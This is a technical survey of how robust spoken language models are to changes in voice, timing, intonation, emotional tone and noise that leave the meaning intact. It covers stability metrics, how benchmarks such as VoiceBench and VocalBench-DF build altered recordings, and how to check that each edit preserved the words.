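# Robustness of spoken language models to changes of sound that keep the meaning

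## Spoken language models and changes of sound that keep meaning

A spoken language model is a language model that takes speech as input and answers in text or speech. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these models into models of speech alone, models of speech and text together, and text language models with a speech encoder attached. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

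Everyone who types "What is the capital of France?" sends the same string of characters, but each time someone says it the recording is different, because voice, speed, mood and room all affect the sound. The right answer is still Paris. A spoken language model is robust to changes of sound if it tends to keep giving the right answer, or at least the same answer, when the recording changes and the right answer does not. The difference between "right" and "same" matters because a model can give the same wrong answer to every recording.

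### From a waveform to an answer

Suppose the question takes two seconds to say. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, the recording is a list of 32,000 numbers, and nothing in the list marks where one word stops and the next begins.

A cascade first runs a speech recogniser, which turns the 32,000 numbers into six written words. A text language model then uses those words to produce "Paris". If the user expects a spoken reply, text-to-speech software reads the answer out. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models like this. Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, but list delay, errors that compound from stage to stage, and the loss of everything in the sound except the words as drawbacks. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a small example of how errors compound. A recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie", the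 one word in the question that pointed to Canada, and the language model chose New York over Toronto.

The transcript also filters out differences in sound that don't change the recognised words. If a calm recording and an irritated one produce the same transcript, the language model receives identical input and, with random sampling switched off, gives the same answer. A cascade's stability therefore depends mostly on how stable its recogniser is.

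An end-to-end model has no written transcript in the middle. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, a speech encoder Enc maps the waveform to a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound. An adapter Adp then converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses for its own word representations, and usually shortens the sequence. The language model Seq takes the adapted speech vectors together with any text prompt and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

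next token = Seq(Adp(Enc(recording)), text so far)

The adapter is often a small neural network that resizes each vector. The other common choice is a Q-Former, which uses a fixed set of learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder's output. The amount of sound each adapter vector covers varies widely between models. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 milliseconds for Qwen2-Audio, 80 for Phi-4-Multimodal and 340 for SALMONN, the last being long enough for three or four speech sounds. The two-second question therefore reaches the language model as about 50 vectors in Qwen2-Audio, 25 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 6 in SALMONN.

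Some models approximate sound with a fixed set of codes, called discrete speech units. *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering* (Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter, 2025) uses a system of this type. The WavLM encoder produces vectors, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres. A further step merges consecutive repeats, and a language model takes the resulting string of codes as if it were text. SpiritLM, the model studied in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), likewise feeds units from the HuBERT encoder to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

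Rounding can help or harm robustness. A slight change of voice may disappear because the vector still falls in the same cluster, or it may move the vector into a neighbouring cluster and produce a different code. Arora and colleagues warn that too few clusters blur the phonetic detail, while too many risk letting in traits of the speaker. Merging repeats discards duration, which should hide some changes of tempo. It may hide less than expected, since Chi and colleagues found that only 8% of their units occurred more than three times in a row.

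Unlike a cascade, an end-to-end model has no stage that is guaranteed to discard the speaker's voice or mood. Any audible change can alter the vectors, so if the answer stays the same, training must be the reason. The design is attractive because the model can also use voice and mood to interpret what is said. Sarcasm, for example, often lies in how a sentence sounds, and a transcript of a sarcastic remark can convey the opposite of what the speaker meant.

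Deployed products now mix the two ideas. Advanced Voice Mode, a single model that took in and produced audio, followed the three-model cascade. GPT‑Live, which can listen and speak at once, followed in July 2026. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how GPT‑Live passes harder questions to a second model, such as GPT‑5.5, and brings the result back into the conversation. An irritated tone can then affect the second model's work only to the extent that GPT‑Live passes it on.

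### What spoken question answering asks of a model

Spoken question answering means answering a question when the question, the source passage or both are spoken. It began as listening comprehension. *Spoken SQuAD* (2018) paired spoken passages with written questions and found that text models of the day did worse on automatic transcripts of the passages. The answer can be text or the time span in the recording where the answer occurs. *LibriSQA* (2023) notes that a cascade, which discards the audio after transcribing it, cannot effectively answer certain questions about the speaker.

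Many newer tests drop the passage and rely on what the model already knows. For *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues took accented spoken questions that originally came with passages and presented the questions alone, reasoning that nobody reads a long passage to a voice assistant. To make this fair, they kept only questions that at least one of three strong text models had answered correctly without the passage. *VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) converts 13,938 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects, including the answer options, into speech and requires the model to speak its answer.

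A model that does well on such a test has recovered the words, worked out what they ask, known or found the answer, and expressed it in the expected form. A wrong mark does not show which of these steps failed. *Spoken Question Answering and Speech Continuation Using Spectrogram-Powered LLM* (2023) describes one common procedure for marking spoken answers, in which a recogniser transcribes the model's reply and the reply counts as correct if the transcript contains the expected text. Under this procedure, a correct answer such as "Paris" can be marked wrong because the model spoke it unclearly.

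### Preserved meaning, stability and correctness

Let x be a recording, g an alteration such as speeding it up, and y(x) the correct answer to the task for that recording. The alteration preserves meaning for the task when

y(g(x)) = y(x).

This condition is about the recording and the task, and mentions no model. Now let f(x) be the answer that a model gives. The model is stable under the alteration when

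f(g(x)) = f(x).

Two outputs count as equal here if they give the same answer, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. An agent is perfectly invariant to a rewording only if its answers to the original and reworded versions are equal for every problem in the set. Few systems could meet this standard, so the paper measures how far each one falls short.

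The second condition, stability, can hold even when the model's answers are wrong. If the correct answer is Paris, a model that answers Lyon to both the calm and the hurried voice is stable but wrong both times. A model that changes its answer from Lyon to Paris is unstable, but its answer has improved. If a stable model answers the original correctly and the alteration preserves meaning, its answer to the altered recording is also correct, because f(g(x)) = f(x) = y(x) = y(g(x)). *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a study of noise and missing audio, reports accuracy and consistency separately. A refusal counts as incorrect for accuracy, but a model that refuses both the clean and the altered question counts as consistent.

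Not every study makes this separation. Cui and colleagues define robustness as consistent question-answering accuracy when the content stays the same and the audio varies, which is a weaker requirement than stability on each question. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in the original voice and 60 right in a new one, the two sets of 60 may share as few as 20 questions, so as many as 80 answers could have switched between right and wrong without changing the accuracy. In their results, SPIRIT-LM scored 20.84% with both the "alloy" and "fable" synthetic voices, but it may not have got the same questions right. SpeechGPT scored between 0.00% and 0.02% across all eleven sets of recordings, which is consistent under this definition. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the most likely explanation is that SpeechGPT rarely produced an answer in the required form.

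Whether a change of sound keeps the meaning depends on the task. If a speaker asks "What is the capital of France?" calmly in one recording and angrily in another, the answer is Paris both times. But if the recordings come with the written question "How does the speaker feel?", the correct answer is "calm" for the first and "angry" for the second. Tests can use such pairs to check that a model responds to sound when it should.

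Whether a change of sound preserves the correct answer can depend on the answer's form. If the answer is a time span, playing the passage at double speed changes it, because words that began at 40 seconds now begin at 20. The correct answer for the altered audio, y(g(x)), then literally differs from the original answer, y(x), even though every word is intact. A fair test has to convert the times or compare the words inside the two spans.

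Whether a change of sound keeps the meaning also depends on its strength. *AnchorPrompt* masks a recording by silencing randomly chosen 100-millisecond pieces until 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of it is gone. At 100%, no listener could know what the speaker asked, and the paper treats refusal as the target behaviour. y(x) is therefore best read as the answer that a competent listener would accept given the recording, rather than the answer to whatever the speaker had in mind. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) applies the label "content-preserving" to noise and reverberation at several strengths. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels barely affected overall word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number spoken), but strong reverberation raised it for some recognisers. These errors do not prove that people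 would also miss the words, but they are a reason to doubt that the label fits every strength.

### When the words are enough

Billa describes the dependence on the task in terms of information. Let A be the audio, T the transcript that a recogniser makes from it, and Y the correct answer, all of which vary across the items in a test set. The mutual information I(A;Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer, in bits, from hearing the audio. The vertical bar in I(A;Y|T) means "given", so I(A;Y|T) is the average further reduction from hearing the audio once the transcript is known. A task is text-sufficient when I(A;Y|T) is close to 0.

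Billa also defines an "acoustic surplus", I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), which is the information the audio gives about the answer minus the information the transcript gives. This surplus equals I(A;Y|T). The recogniser computes T from A, so having both is no more informative than having A alone, and the chain rule for mutual information gives I(A;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(A;Y|T).

A set of recordings might contain people asking for the capitals of many countries, half of them angrily and half calmly, with the mood unrelated to the country. If the task is to name the capital, an accurate transcript is enough to determine the answer, so I(A;Y|T) is 0. When the task is to name the mood instead, the transcript doesn't help but the sound determines the answer, so I(A;Y|T) is 1 bit. Billa classifies factual questions, topic classification and sentiment analysis as text-sufficient, and emotion recognition and sarcasm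 detection as text-insufficient. Billa hypothesizes that on text-sufficient tasks, an end-to-end model should behave like a cascade built on the same language model, item by item.

A question is text-sufficient if its words alone determine the answer. Any change to the sound that keeps those words the same and audible also keeps the meaning, so nobody has to check each recording for changes in what the tone implies. This is a good reason to build robustness tests from factual questions.

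The measure has some limitations. It is an average, so a test set can score near 0 and still contain a few items that depend on tone. It also depends on the recogniser. Billa points out that if the transcript loses the word "France", it is no longer enough to answer the question, though anyone listening could. The measure also describes a dataset more than a type of task. Billa's sentiment items were written film-review sentences read by synthetic voices, so they don't show whether tone of voice matters for judging sentiment in, say, a recorded complaint call.

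Even when the words are enough to answer a question, prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech) can convey some of the same information. Chi and colleagues trained a model on passages with everything above 300 hertz filtered out, which removes most of what distinguishes one word from another but leaves much of the melody and rhythm. On a 100-point scale of overlap between the predicted and true answer spans, the filtered speech scored 18.3, compared with 6.0 for white noise and 36.0 for a model trained and tested on natural speech. The prosody evidently gives some hint of where the answer lies, though traces of the words may also have helped, since the filter is imperfect. If a model came to rely on that hint, an alteration that removed it would change the model's answer without changing the correct one, which is the kind of fault a stability test is meant to find. However,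 Chi and colleagues found that models relied mainly on the words when they had them.

### Four families of alteration

Existing tests group their alterations in different ways. Chen and colleagues use speaker, environment and content, while Cui and colleagues use speakers, speaking styles and audio quality. Sorting alterations by the feature of speech that changes helps show where the correct answer might change too.

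| Family | What changes | Do the words change? | When the correct answer may change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and recording conditions | Voice, age, accent, microphone, noise, echo | No | The task is about the speaker or the place, or noise hides a word |
| Timing and disfluency | Speed, pauses, fillers, repetitions, restarts | Often | The answer is a time span, or a restart leaves two versions of the question |
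| Intonation and emphasis | Movement of pitch, choice of stressed word | No | Stress or pitch decides what the sentence claims or asks |
| Emotional tone | Anger, joy, boredom and so on in the voice | No | The task is about feeling, or the tone signals sarcasm |

Cui and colleagues shift the pitch of a whole question by up to five semitones and classify this as a change of speaking style. It fits better with changes of speaker, because it moves the whole voice up or down without changing its melody. Chi and colleagues flatten pitch and loudness to their average over an utterance. This removes the melody, so it is a change of intonation.

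The formal definition does not cover one effect of timing. Older voice assistants waited for silence before answering, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could mistake even a brief pause for the end of the turn. A speaker who says "What is the capital of", hesitates, and then adds "France" might get a reply to an incomplete question. The full recording preserves the meaning, but the model responded before receiving all of it. GPT‑Live has no separate detector for the end of a turn, which removes this cause.

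Disfluencies, such as "um" or a restarted phrase, are the only family of changes that routinely alters the transcript, which risks changing the meaning. To limit this risk, *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite written questions as spoken ones but requires every number, name, unit and quantity to stay unchanged. The model adds hesitations at about 5% of words for casual speech and 1.5% for formal speech.

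All four families cover variation that ordinary speakers and rooms produce. They exclude noise that an attacker optimises to make a model fail, which is studied in work such as *Never Stop Speaking* (2026).

Moving the emphasis is one of three kinds of alteration that may not keep the meaning, even on a factual task. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the answer is Paris whether the speaker stresses "capital" or "France". But stress can change the answer when the sentence is "Lena only lent Mark the bike" and the question is whether Lena lent the bike to anyone else. If the speaker stresses "Mark", the answer is no. If the speaker stresses "bike", the sentence means that Lena lent Mark nothing else, and someone else may have borrowed the bike. The StressTest benchmark builds its items from sentences whose meaning depends on stress in this way. Chi and colleagues cite earlier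 research in which misplaced stress led human listeners to wrong inferences, so an editor who moves the stress at random cannot assume that the meaning is unchanged.

Mispronunciation is harmless as long as listeners can tell which word was meant. The examples in *VoxEval*, "libary" and "Febuary", each have only one plausible correction. A slip that produces another real word can change the meaning. If someone asking for the capital of Austria says "Australia" by mistake, listeners can't detect the error and would answer "Canberra".

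Self-correction is the hardest change to classify. One *VoxEval* example asks for the value of "five times, no, I mean, four times two". By ordinary convention the speaker has withdrawn the five, so the answer is 8. The change therefore preserves the meaning of "four times two" only for a listener who applies the correction. A model that answers 10 has failed to do this, which is more than failing to tolerate a hesitation. The rule that every number must stay unchanged doesn't settle this case, because the four is still there but the recording now also contains a wrong number.

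## Building altered recordings from transcripts and linguistic annotation

A stability test needs an original recording of each question, x, and at least one altered version, g(x). Asking someone to repeat the question with one extra pause rarely works, because the speaker's pitch, speed and loudness change too. Researchers therefore make the altered version either by editing the transcript and having text-to-speech (TTS) software read it out, or by editing the sound of an existing recording.

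### Editing the words and synthesising the speech

Speech synthesis needs text that can be read aloud, but many test questions contain symbols, formulas or blanks. To build VoiceBench, a set of 6,783 spoken instructions for testing voice assistants, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions that lacked human recordings. It expanded abbreviations, wrote numbers and dates as words, and replaced characters such as "$" and "#" with their names. They also dropped mathematics and coding questions from some of their source sets because such questions are hard to convey by voice.

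Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, kept the technical questions and put more work into rewriting them. Their BiasInEar dataset turns 400 multiple-choice questions into English, Chinese and Korean speech, in seven accents. The language model GPT OSS 120B rewrote each question and its options under eight rules. One rule uses the school subject to interpret ambiguous symbols, so "ms" becomes "millisecond" in physics. Another replaces a gap in a sentence with the word "blank". Without this rule, the TTS software stopped reading a question about the North Star when it reached the gap.

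Rewriting a question for speech can make it easier. In BiasInEar, the formula for one ion becomes "hydrogen phosphate" and "GATT" becomes the full name of the trade agreement, which helps anyone who didn't recognise the short form. This doesn't affect comparisons between two spoken versions with the same wording, but it complicates comparisons with the original written question, because the wording differs as well as the medium.

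Once the text is speakable, a program marks the places where it could make a change. The France question has six words and five gaps between them. Using a pronunciation dictionary, the program can also split "capital" into seven phonemes, or speech sounds. It can then put a filler in a gap, repeat a word, or repeat part of a word.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, did this by rule for 2,300 factual questions. Their benchmark tests how well models cope with disfluent speech, including the kind associated with Parkinson's disease or stroke. They too illustrate their rules with the France question. A repetition gives "What is the ca-ca-capital of France-France?", and a filler gives "What is the capital of, um, France?". For a pause, the program adds silence between two words. It chooses the places for all three at random, and the settings depend on the severity level:

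| Setting | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a filler | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Minimum and maximum number of fillers | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Probability of a pause | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Length of each pause, in seconds | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.3–0.9 |

These settings change short questions a lot. If the pause probability applies to each gap separately and every length in the range is equally likely, the France question gets an average of 1.5 pauses totaling 0.45 seconds at the mild level, and 3.5 pauses totaling 2.1 seconds at the severe level. The severe level would make a two-second recording about twice as long. The minimum of three fillers would give something like "What, um, is the, uh, capital of, you know, France?" This is one filler for every two words, ten times the rate of hesitations that *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* uses for casual speech.

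Three other rules in VocalBench-DF add whole sentences. A correction inserts a different, randomly chosen question before the real one and withdraws it with "No, wait, I mean". A "restart" puts irrelevant sentences, written by the language model Qwen3-8B, before the question. A "reback" puts them after the question, followed by a request to answer the question at the beginning. Liu and colleagues list durations for these last two alterations from 28 seconds for a mild restart to 95 seconds for a severe reback. With a two-second question, they mostly test whether a model can find the question in a long recording.

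A language model can also insert the speech errors. For another part of VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a few examples and had it add one kind of error at a time to clean questions. With a repeat, "What's the placebo phenomenon?" becomes "What's the the the placebo phenomenon?", and with a mispronunciation, "phenomenon" becomes "phenomemon". In a repair, the speaker starts to say "nocebo" and corrects it to "placebo". A person might make that slip, but a random rule would be unlikely to produce it. However, no fixed rule determines where the error goes, and the language model can change other words too. The label "pause" also differs between benchmarks, meaning a spoken "uh" in VoiceBench and silence in VocalBench-DF.

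The last step is to synthesise the original and altered texts in the same voice. Wei and colleagues used two voices from Google's Gemini TTS, Orus and Zephyr, with a one-line instruction that named the language and accent. Liu and colleagues used CosyVoice, which imitates the voice in a short sample, and picked the samples at random for variety. If the clean and disfluent versions of a question have different voices, a changed answer could be due to either the voice or the disfluency. Averaging over 2,300 questions removes much of the effect of voice differences from the overall score, but not from the comparison within any single pair.

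Even with a fixed voice, the delivery can change. TTS software generates pitch and timing for the sentence as a whole, so adding "um" before "France" can also alter how "What is the capital" sounds. Many systems also sample randomly, so they produce a slightly different recording each time. A simple control is to synthesise the unaltered question twice and count how often the model's answer differs between the two recordings.

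### Finding words and phrases in a recording

To edit a recording instead, a researcher first has to know where each word is. Forced alignment finds this out by matching the recording to its known transcript. Wagner and Zusag (2026), in *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*, call the Montreal Forced Aligner the de facto standard. It works roughly as follows:

1. It converts the transcript into a sequence of phonemes.
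2. It divides the recording into frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and summarises the sound of each frame in a few dozen numbers. A two-second recording has 200 frames.
3. For each frame, a statistical model estimates how likely each phoneme would be to produce that sound.
4. A search looks for the most probable way to share out the 200 frames among the phonemes, keeping the phonemes in order. The places where one word's frames end and the next word's begin are the word boundaries.

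The transcript gives the sounds and their order, so the aligner only has to find when each one starts and ends. It can be trained without hand-marked boundaries. In the recipe that Wagner and Zusag follow, the first pass gives every phoneme in a recording the same number of frames. The program uses this division to estimate what each phoneme sounds like, divides the frames again using those estimates, and repeats the cycle 40 times. On read speech, the best released version of the Montreal aligner places word boundaries an average of 19 milliseconds off.

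The table below shows what alignment and annotation could produce for the France question. The times and break labels are invented for illustration.

| Word | Start (s) | End (s) | Part of speech | Does a phrase start or end after this word? | ToBI break after this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.20 | 0.42 | Pronoun | Yes | 1 |
| is | 0.42 | 0.55 | Verb | Yes | 1 |
| the | 0.55 | 0.66 | Determiner | No | 1 |
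| capital | 0.66 | 1.14 | Noun | Yes | 1 |
| of | 1.14 | 1.25 | Preposition | No | 1 |
| France | 1.25 | 1.78 | Proper noun (a place) | Yes, the sentence ends | 4 |

A tagger labels the parts of speech and a parser finds the phrases, both from the transcript alone. The parser joins "the capital" and "of France" into "the capital of France", then groups that phrase with "is". The table counts only phrases of two or more words.

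The last column describes the sound. ToBI, short for Tones and Break Indices, is a system for writing down the prosody of American English. Annotators listen to a recording and mark the important pitch movements. They also rate how strong the break sounds after each word:

- 0: the two words run together, as when "did you" becomes "didja"
- 1: an ordinary word boundary
- 2: an in-between case where the cues conflict
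- 3: the end of a minor phrase
- 4: the end of a full intonation phrase, as at the end of most sentences

The parse depends only on the words, so it is the same for every speaker, but ToBI labels can differ each time someone says the sentence. The France question has three phrase edges before its last word, yet someone who says it without hesitating may produce no break stronger than 1 at any of them. A researcher therefore has to choose whether "a pause at a phrase boundary" means a boundary in the parse or one in the ToBI labels.

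Syntax and prosody overlap somewhat. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) used the Montreal aligner to measure word durations and pauses in 298,000 sentences of conversation and 44,000 from audiobooks, then trained models to predict each sentence's parse. In conversation, these cues reduced uncertainty about the parse by up to 10.2%, mainly by indicating where phrases begin and end. The cues gave no detectable extra information to a model that already had the words. A pause in the middle of a phrase therefore contradicts a fairly weak cue, which is redundant once a model has recognised the words.

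### The same pause in two places

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the position of a pause affects the answer. A 600-millisecond pause is 9,600 samples long at 16,000 samples per second. Inserting it 0.55 seconds into the recording (after sample 8,800) puts it at the start of "the capital of France". Inserting it at 0.66 seconds (after sample 10,560) splits "the" from "capital":

- At a phrase boundary: "What is … the capital of France?"
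- Inside a phrase: "What is the … capital of France?"

Both recordings last 2.6 seconds and contain the same speech from the same speaker, with the same amount of added silence. They differ only in where the pause falls, so if a model answers "Paris" to one and "Lyon" to the other, the position of the pause must be the reason. Comparing each version with the original recording tests whether adding a pause has any effect at all.

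The pause inside the phrase still comes one word later than the other pause, a small difference unrelated to phrase boundaries. With many questions, a researcher can balance the positions so that neither type of pause tends to come later. If the alignment is slightly late, the edit at 0.66 seconds can cut into the "c" of "capital". In a recording with background noise, digital silence can sound like a dropout, so it is better to fill the gap with noise from the same room and fade the joins.

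Comparing the two paused versions with each other also cancels an effect of how the models divide sound into time steps. The pause lasts exactly 15 of Qwen2-Audio's 40-millisecond steps, but 7.5 of Phi-4-Multimodal's 80-millisecond steps. In Phi-4-Multimodal, all the speech after the pause is therefore shifted by half a step relative to the step boundaries, which could alter the vectors slightly even though the speech is the same. From "capital" onwards, this shift is identical in both paused versions.

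In 2023, de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models*. They took segments of two to five seconds from professionally read radio news with ToBI labels. Each segment began and ended at a level-4 break and contained one break of level 3 or 4 in between. They deleted every annotated pause, blending 10 milliseconds of sound on each side of the cut, and then inserted a single 400-millisecond pause.

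One of their segments is "She went to jail for what appeared to be a murder". The natural version has a pause after "jail", where the newsreader made a level-4 break, while the unnatural version has one between "to" and "be", where the break is only level 1. In a second task, the more natural version has a pause between "went" and "to", where the break is also weak, and the less natural version has one in the middle of "appeared".

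De Seyssel and colleagues had to delete the original pauses. If they had left in the pause after "jail", the unnatural version would have had two pauses and run longer than the natural one. A segment has only one natural place for the pause but many unnatural ones, so they chose unnatural places that matched the natural ones overall in distance from the start and end of the segment, in both syllables and seconds. The test and development sets together contain 2,617 pairs for the first task and 2,589 for the second.

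ProsAudit checks which version of a pair a speech-only language model rates as more probable, so guessing would score 50%. On the first task, STELA, a model trained on 3,200 hours of audiobooks, preferred the natural version in 74.9% of pairs. Native English speakers chose it 80.5% of the time on a separate subset. On the second task, the listeners scored only 60.4%, probably because both versions sound odd, while the best model reached 72.9%. These models were evidently sensitive to where a pause fell, but ProsAudit includes no questions, so it doesn't show whether a badly placed pause would change a model's answer to one.

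Some of the models merged repeated sound codes, which discards most of the information about how long a pause lasts. On the first task, merging lowered STELA's score from 74.9% to 58.5% but raised the score of another model, GSLM, from 58.1% to 66.5%. So a model can still be sensitive to where a pause occurs after losing most of the information about its length.

Speakers usually mark a strong break with more than silence, for instance by lengthening the last word and changing pitch. Deleting the pause after "jail" leaves these other cues in place. The natural version therefore puts a pause back where the delivery already suggests one, while the unnatural version puts it where no other cue does. As a result, ProsAudit measures how well a pause fits the rest of the delivery. In the France recording, the speaker marked no strong break after either "is" or "the", so these cues support neither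 pause. The two pauses differ in syntactic position, but both follow a level-1 break in ToBI terms.

### Changing speed, pitch and noise

Playing a recording faster is the simplest way to shorten it, but it also raises the pitch. A phase vocoder changes the speed without changing the pitch. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, splits each frame into its component frequencies, and measures the strength and phase (position in the cycle) of each frequency. To slow the speech down, it spaces the frames further apart, keeps the frequencies the same, and adjusts the phases so that each frequency continues smoothly from one frame to the next.

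This method works worst on short, sharp sounds. The bursts of "p" and "t" in "capital" depend on many frequencies peaking at the same instant. When the phases no longer line up, the bursts blur, and the whole voice can sound hollow or echoing.

PSOLA, short for pitch-synchronous overlap-add, changes pitch without changing speed. It finds each cycle of the vocal folds, which lasts 8.3 milliseconds in a voice at 120 hertz, and cuts out a snippet about two cycles long around it. Placing the snippets closer together raises the pitch, and spacing them out lowers it. To raise the voice one semitone, from 120 to 127 hertz, the program places them 7.9 milliseconds apart. Half a second of speech then needs about 64 snippets instead of 60, so the program uses four of them twice. The vowels stay recognisable because their resonances are in the waveform within each snippet, which the program doesn't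 change.

PSOLA depends on finding the cycles correctly, but sounds such as "f" and "s" have no cycles, and a creaky voice has irregular ones. A misplaced snippet makes the speech sound rougher, and larger pitch shifts sound more artificial. The largest shift in *VoxEval*, five semitones, raises a 120-hertz voice to 160 hertz.

The same method can make speech more or less melodic. Let p be the pitch at some moment, in semitones, and m the average pitch of the sentence. The edited pitch is

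p′ = m + k(p − m).

Setting k = 1 leaves the melody unchanged, and setting k = 0 makes it flat. If "France" is originally 4 semitones above the average, it moves to 1 semitone above it when k = 0.25 and 7 semitones above it when k = 1.75.

Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, measured what else edits like these change. They altered recordings of people reading neutral sentences, one property at a time, and checked 88 acoustic features. They compared each edited recording with a version processed by the same software with no intended change, and expressed each feature's change in standard deviations of its normal variation within one speaker.

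Speeding speech up by a factor of 1.35 with a phase vocoder changed the measures of speech rate by 0.78 standard deviations, but changed one measure of loudness by 2.53. Slowing it to 0.75 times the original speed had a similar side effect. Shifting the pitch by one semitone with PSOLA had a smaller side effect, changing a measure of irregularity in the vocal-fold cycles by about 0.8 standard deviations. A test labelled "speaking rate" may therefore also test loudness or sound quality.

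Large shifts like these don't always mean audible damage. When Li and colleagues lengthened pauses to 1.75 times their original duration, one measure of frequency balance shifted by 4.12 standard deviations, even though they left the speech unchanged. That measure averages over all the unvoiced parts of the recording, including the pauses, so longer pauses count for more. Speed changes keep speech and pauses in proportion, so the phase vocoder is the more likely cause of the shifts they produce.

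Adding noise is simpler. The program multiplies the noise by a factor a before adding it to the speech. If P(speech) and P(noise) are the average powers of the two recordings and SNR is the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, then

a = √( P(speech) / ( P(noise) × 10^(SNR/10) ) ).

If the speech and the noise start out equally powerful, an SNR of 10 decibels gives a = 0.32. Adding 0.6 seconds of silence to the 2-second France recording lowers its average power by 1.1 decibels, so a program that averages over the whole file will add less noise to the paused version than to the original. Word times from forced alignment prevent this by letting the program measure power only while someone is speaking.

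For VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues added white noise at several signal-to-noise ratios and simulated echoing rooms, low-quality compression and clipping, where the loudest peaks are cut off. They changed speed, pitch and volume with the controls in Google's text-to-speech system instead of editing the audio. This avoids editing artefacts, but each setting requires a new synthesis, so the rest of the delivery may change too.

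### Combining the methods

Synthesis can produce any words in any order, but it may change the delivery of the whole sentence. Editing preserves the speaker's delivery outside the edited part, but it leaves traces and can't supply words the speaker never said. The two methods also work well together. For example, a researcher can synthesise the France question once, align it, and insert the pause in both places, so that every version contains the same speech.

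To test whether the order of the answer options matters, Wei and colleagues synthesised the question and each option as separate clips and joined them in different orders, so that each option's text sounded the same wherever it appeared. They also recorded three people with American, British and Indian accents and used voice-cloning software to produce all 400 English questions in those voices. They then changed the speed and loudness of the cloned recordings.

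Nonverbal sounds can be taken from separate recordings and added to speech. Wagner and Zusag used alignment to find pauses of at least 200 milliseconds in audiobooks, inserted recorded sounds such as laughs and coughs into them, and added matching tags to the transcript. They did this to train an aligner, but the same steps could produce test recordings. One drawback is that the inserted sound usually comes from someone other than the speaker.

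To make an "um" match the speaker's voice, a researcher could synthesise "What is the capital of, um, France?" and then cut out the "um" to make the fluent version. The remaining words would be identical in both recordings, although "of" might still be drawn out in the fluent one, as if a hesitation were coming.

Neither of the two disfluency tests described above uses linguistic annotation to choose where an alteration goes. VocalBench-DF places fillers, repetitions and pauses at random, and VoiceBench uses GPT-4o to choose the positions. Random placement is easy to reproduce and doesn't favour one kind of position, but it can understate a weakness that is limited to one kind. In the France question, three of the five gaps are at phrase edges and the other two are inside phrases. If pauses inside phrases lowered a model's accuracy by 10 points and pauses at phrase edges had no effect, random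 placement in questions like this would show a drop of only 4 points.

Word class also matters. Repeating "the" leaves the question easy to follow, but a garbled repetition of "France" can obscure the one word that determines the answer. Insertions can still be placed at random if the benchmark records the position of each one. Anyone can then tag and parse the transcripts and compare the models' results for insertions at names, function words, phrase edges and phrase interiors.

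## Checking that the meaning survived and only the intended feature changed

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the France recording and "Lyon" to a copy with a pause between "the" and "capital". The pause may have changed the answer, but so may an editing fault, such as a clipped "c", a click at the join or a change in loudness. A test set needs several checks before anyone can attribute the change to the pause.

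| What to check | How to check it | What a tester might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| The words are still intelligible | Speech recognisers, then listeners | The model is fragile, when no listener could have understood the recording either |
| The correct answer is the same | People answer the question from the altered recording alone | The model made a mistake, when the edit had changed the question |
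| The speaker sounds the same | A speaker-recognition model compares the voices | A filler changed the answer, when a new voice did |
| The intended feature moved | Measurement, and listeners who say whether they hear the change | The model copes with the change, when the edit changed almost nothing |
| Other features stayed where they were | Measurement against a copy that went through the same software | Speed changed the answer, when loudness or processing did |

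Most of these mistakes make a model look worse than it is, but an edit that fails to change the intended feature makes it look better, because a model will usually give the same answer to two nearly identical recordings.

Counting wrong words can't replace checking the answer. If one recording of a six-word question about France loses "the" and another loses "France", both have a word error rate (WER) of one in six, or about 0.17, but a listener can answer only the first.

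### Whether the words survived

Wei and colleagues checked the words in BiasInEar twice, once after rewriting the questions for speech and once after synthesising them. In the first check, a program compared the rewritten texts with the originals and flagged about a quarter of them. Reviewers read the flagged texts and corrected errors in 1% of all the English texts, 5% of the Chinese and 4% of the Korean.

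For the audio, they transcribed each clip with two recognisers, Whisper Large v3 and Omnilingual ASR, and compared both transcripts with the text the synthetic voice was supposed to read. They kept the lower of the two word error rates, so a clip looked suspect only if both recognisers got it wrong. They then sorted the clips into four bins by this rate, and people rated about 100 clips per language from the three bins with rates above zero.

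| | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a WER of 0 | 90.7% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 7.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.6 | 1.2% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Above 0.6 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Rated clips with errors severe enough to mislead a listener | 6% | 7% | 8% |

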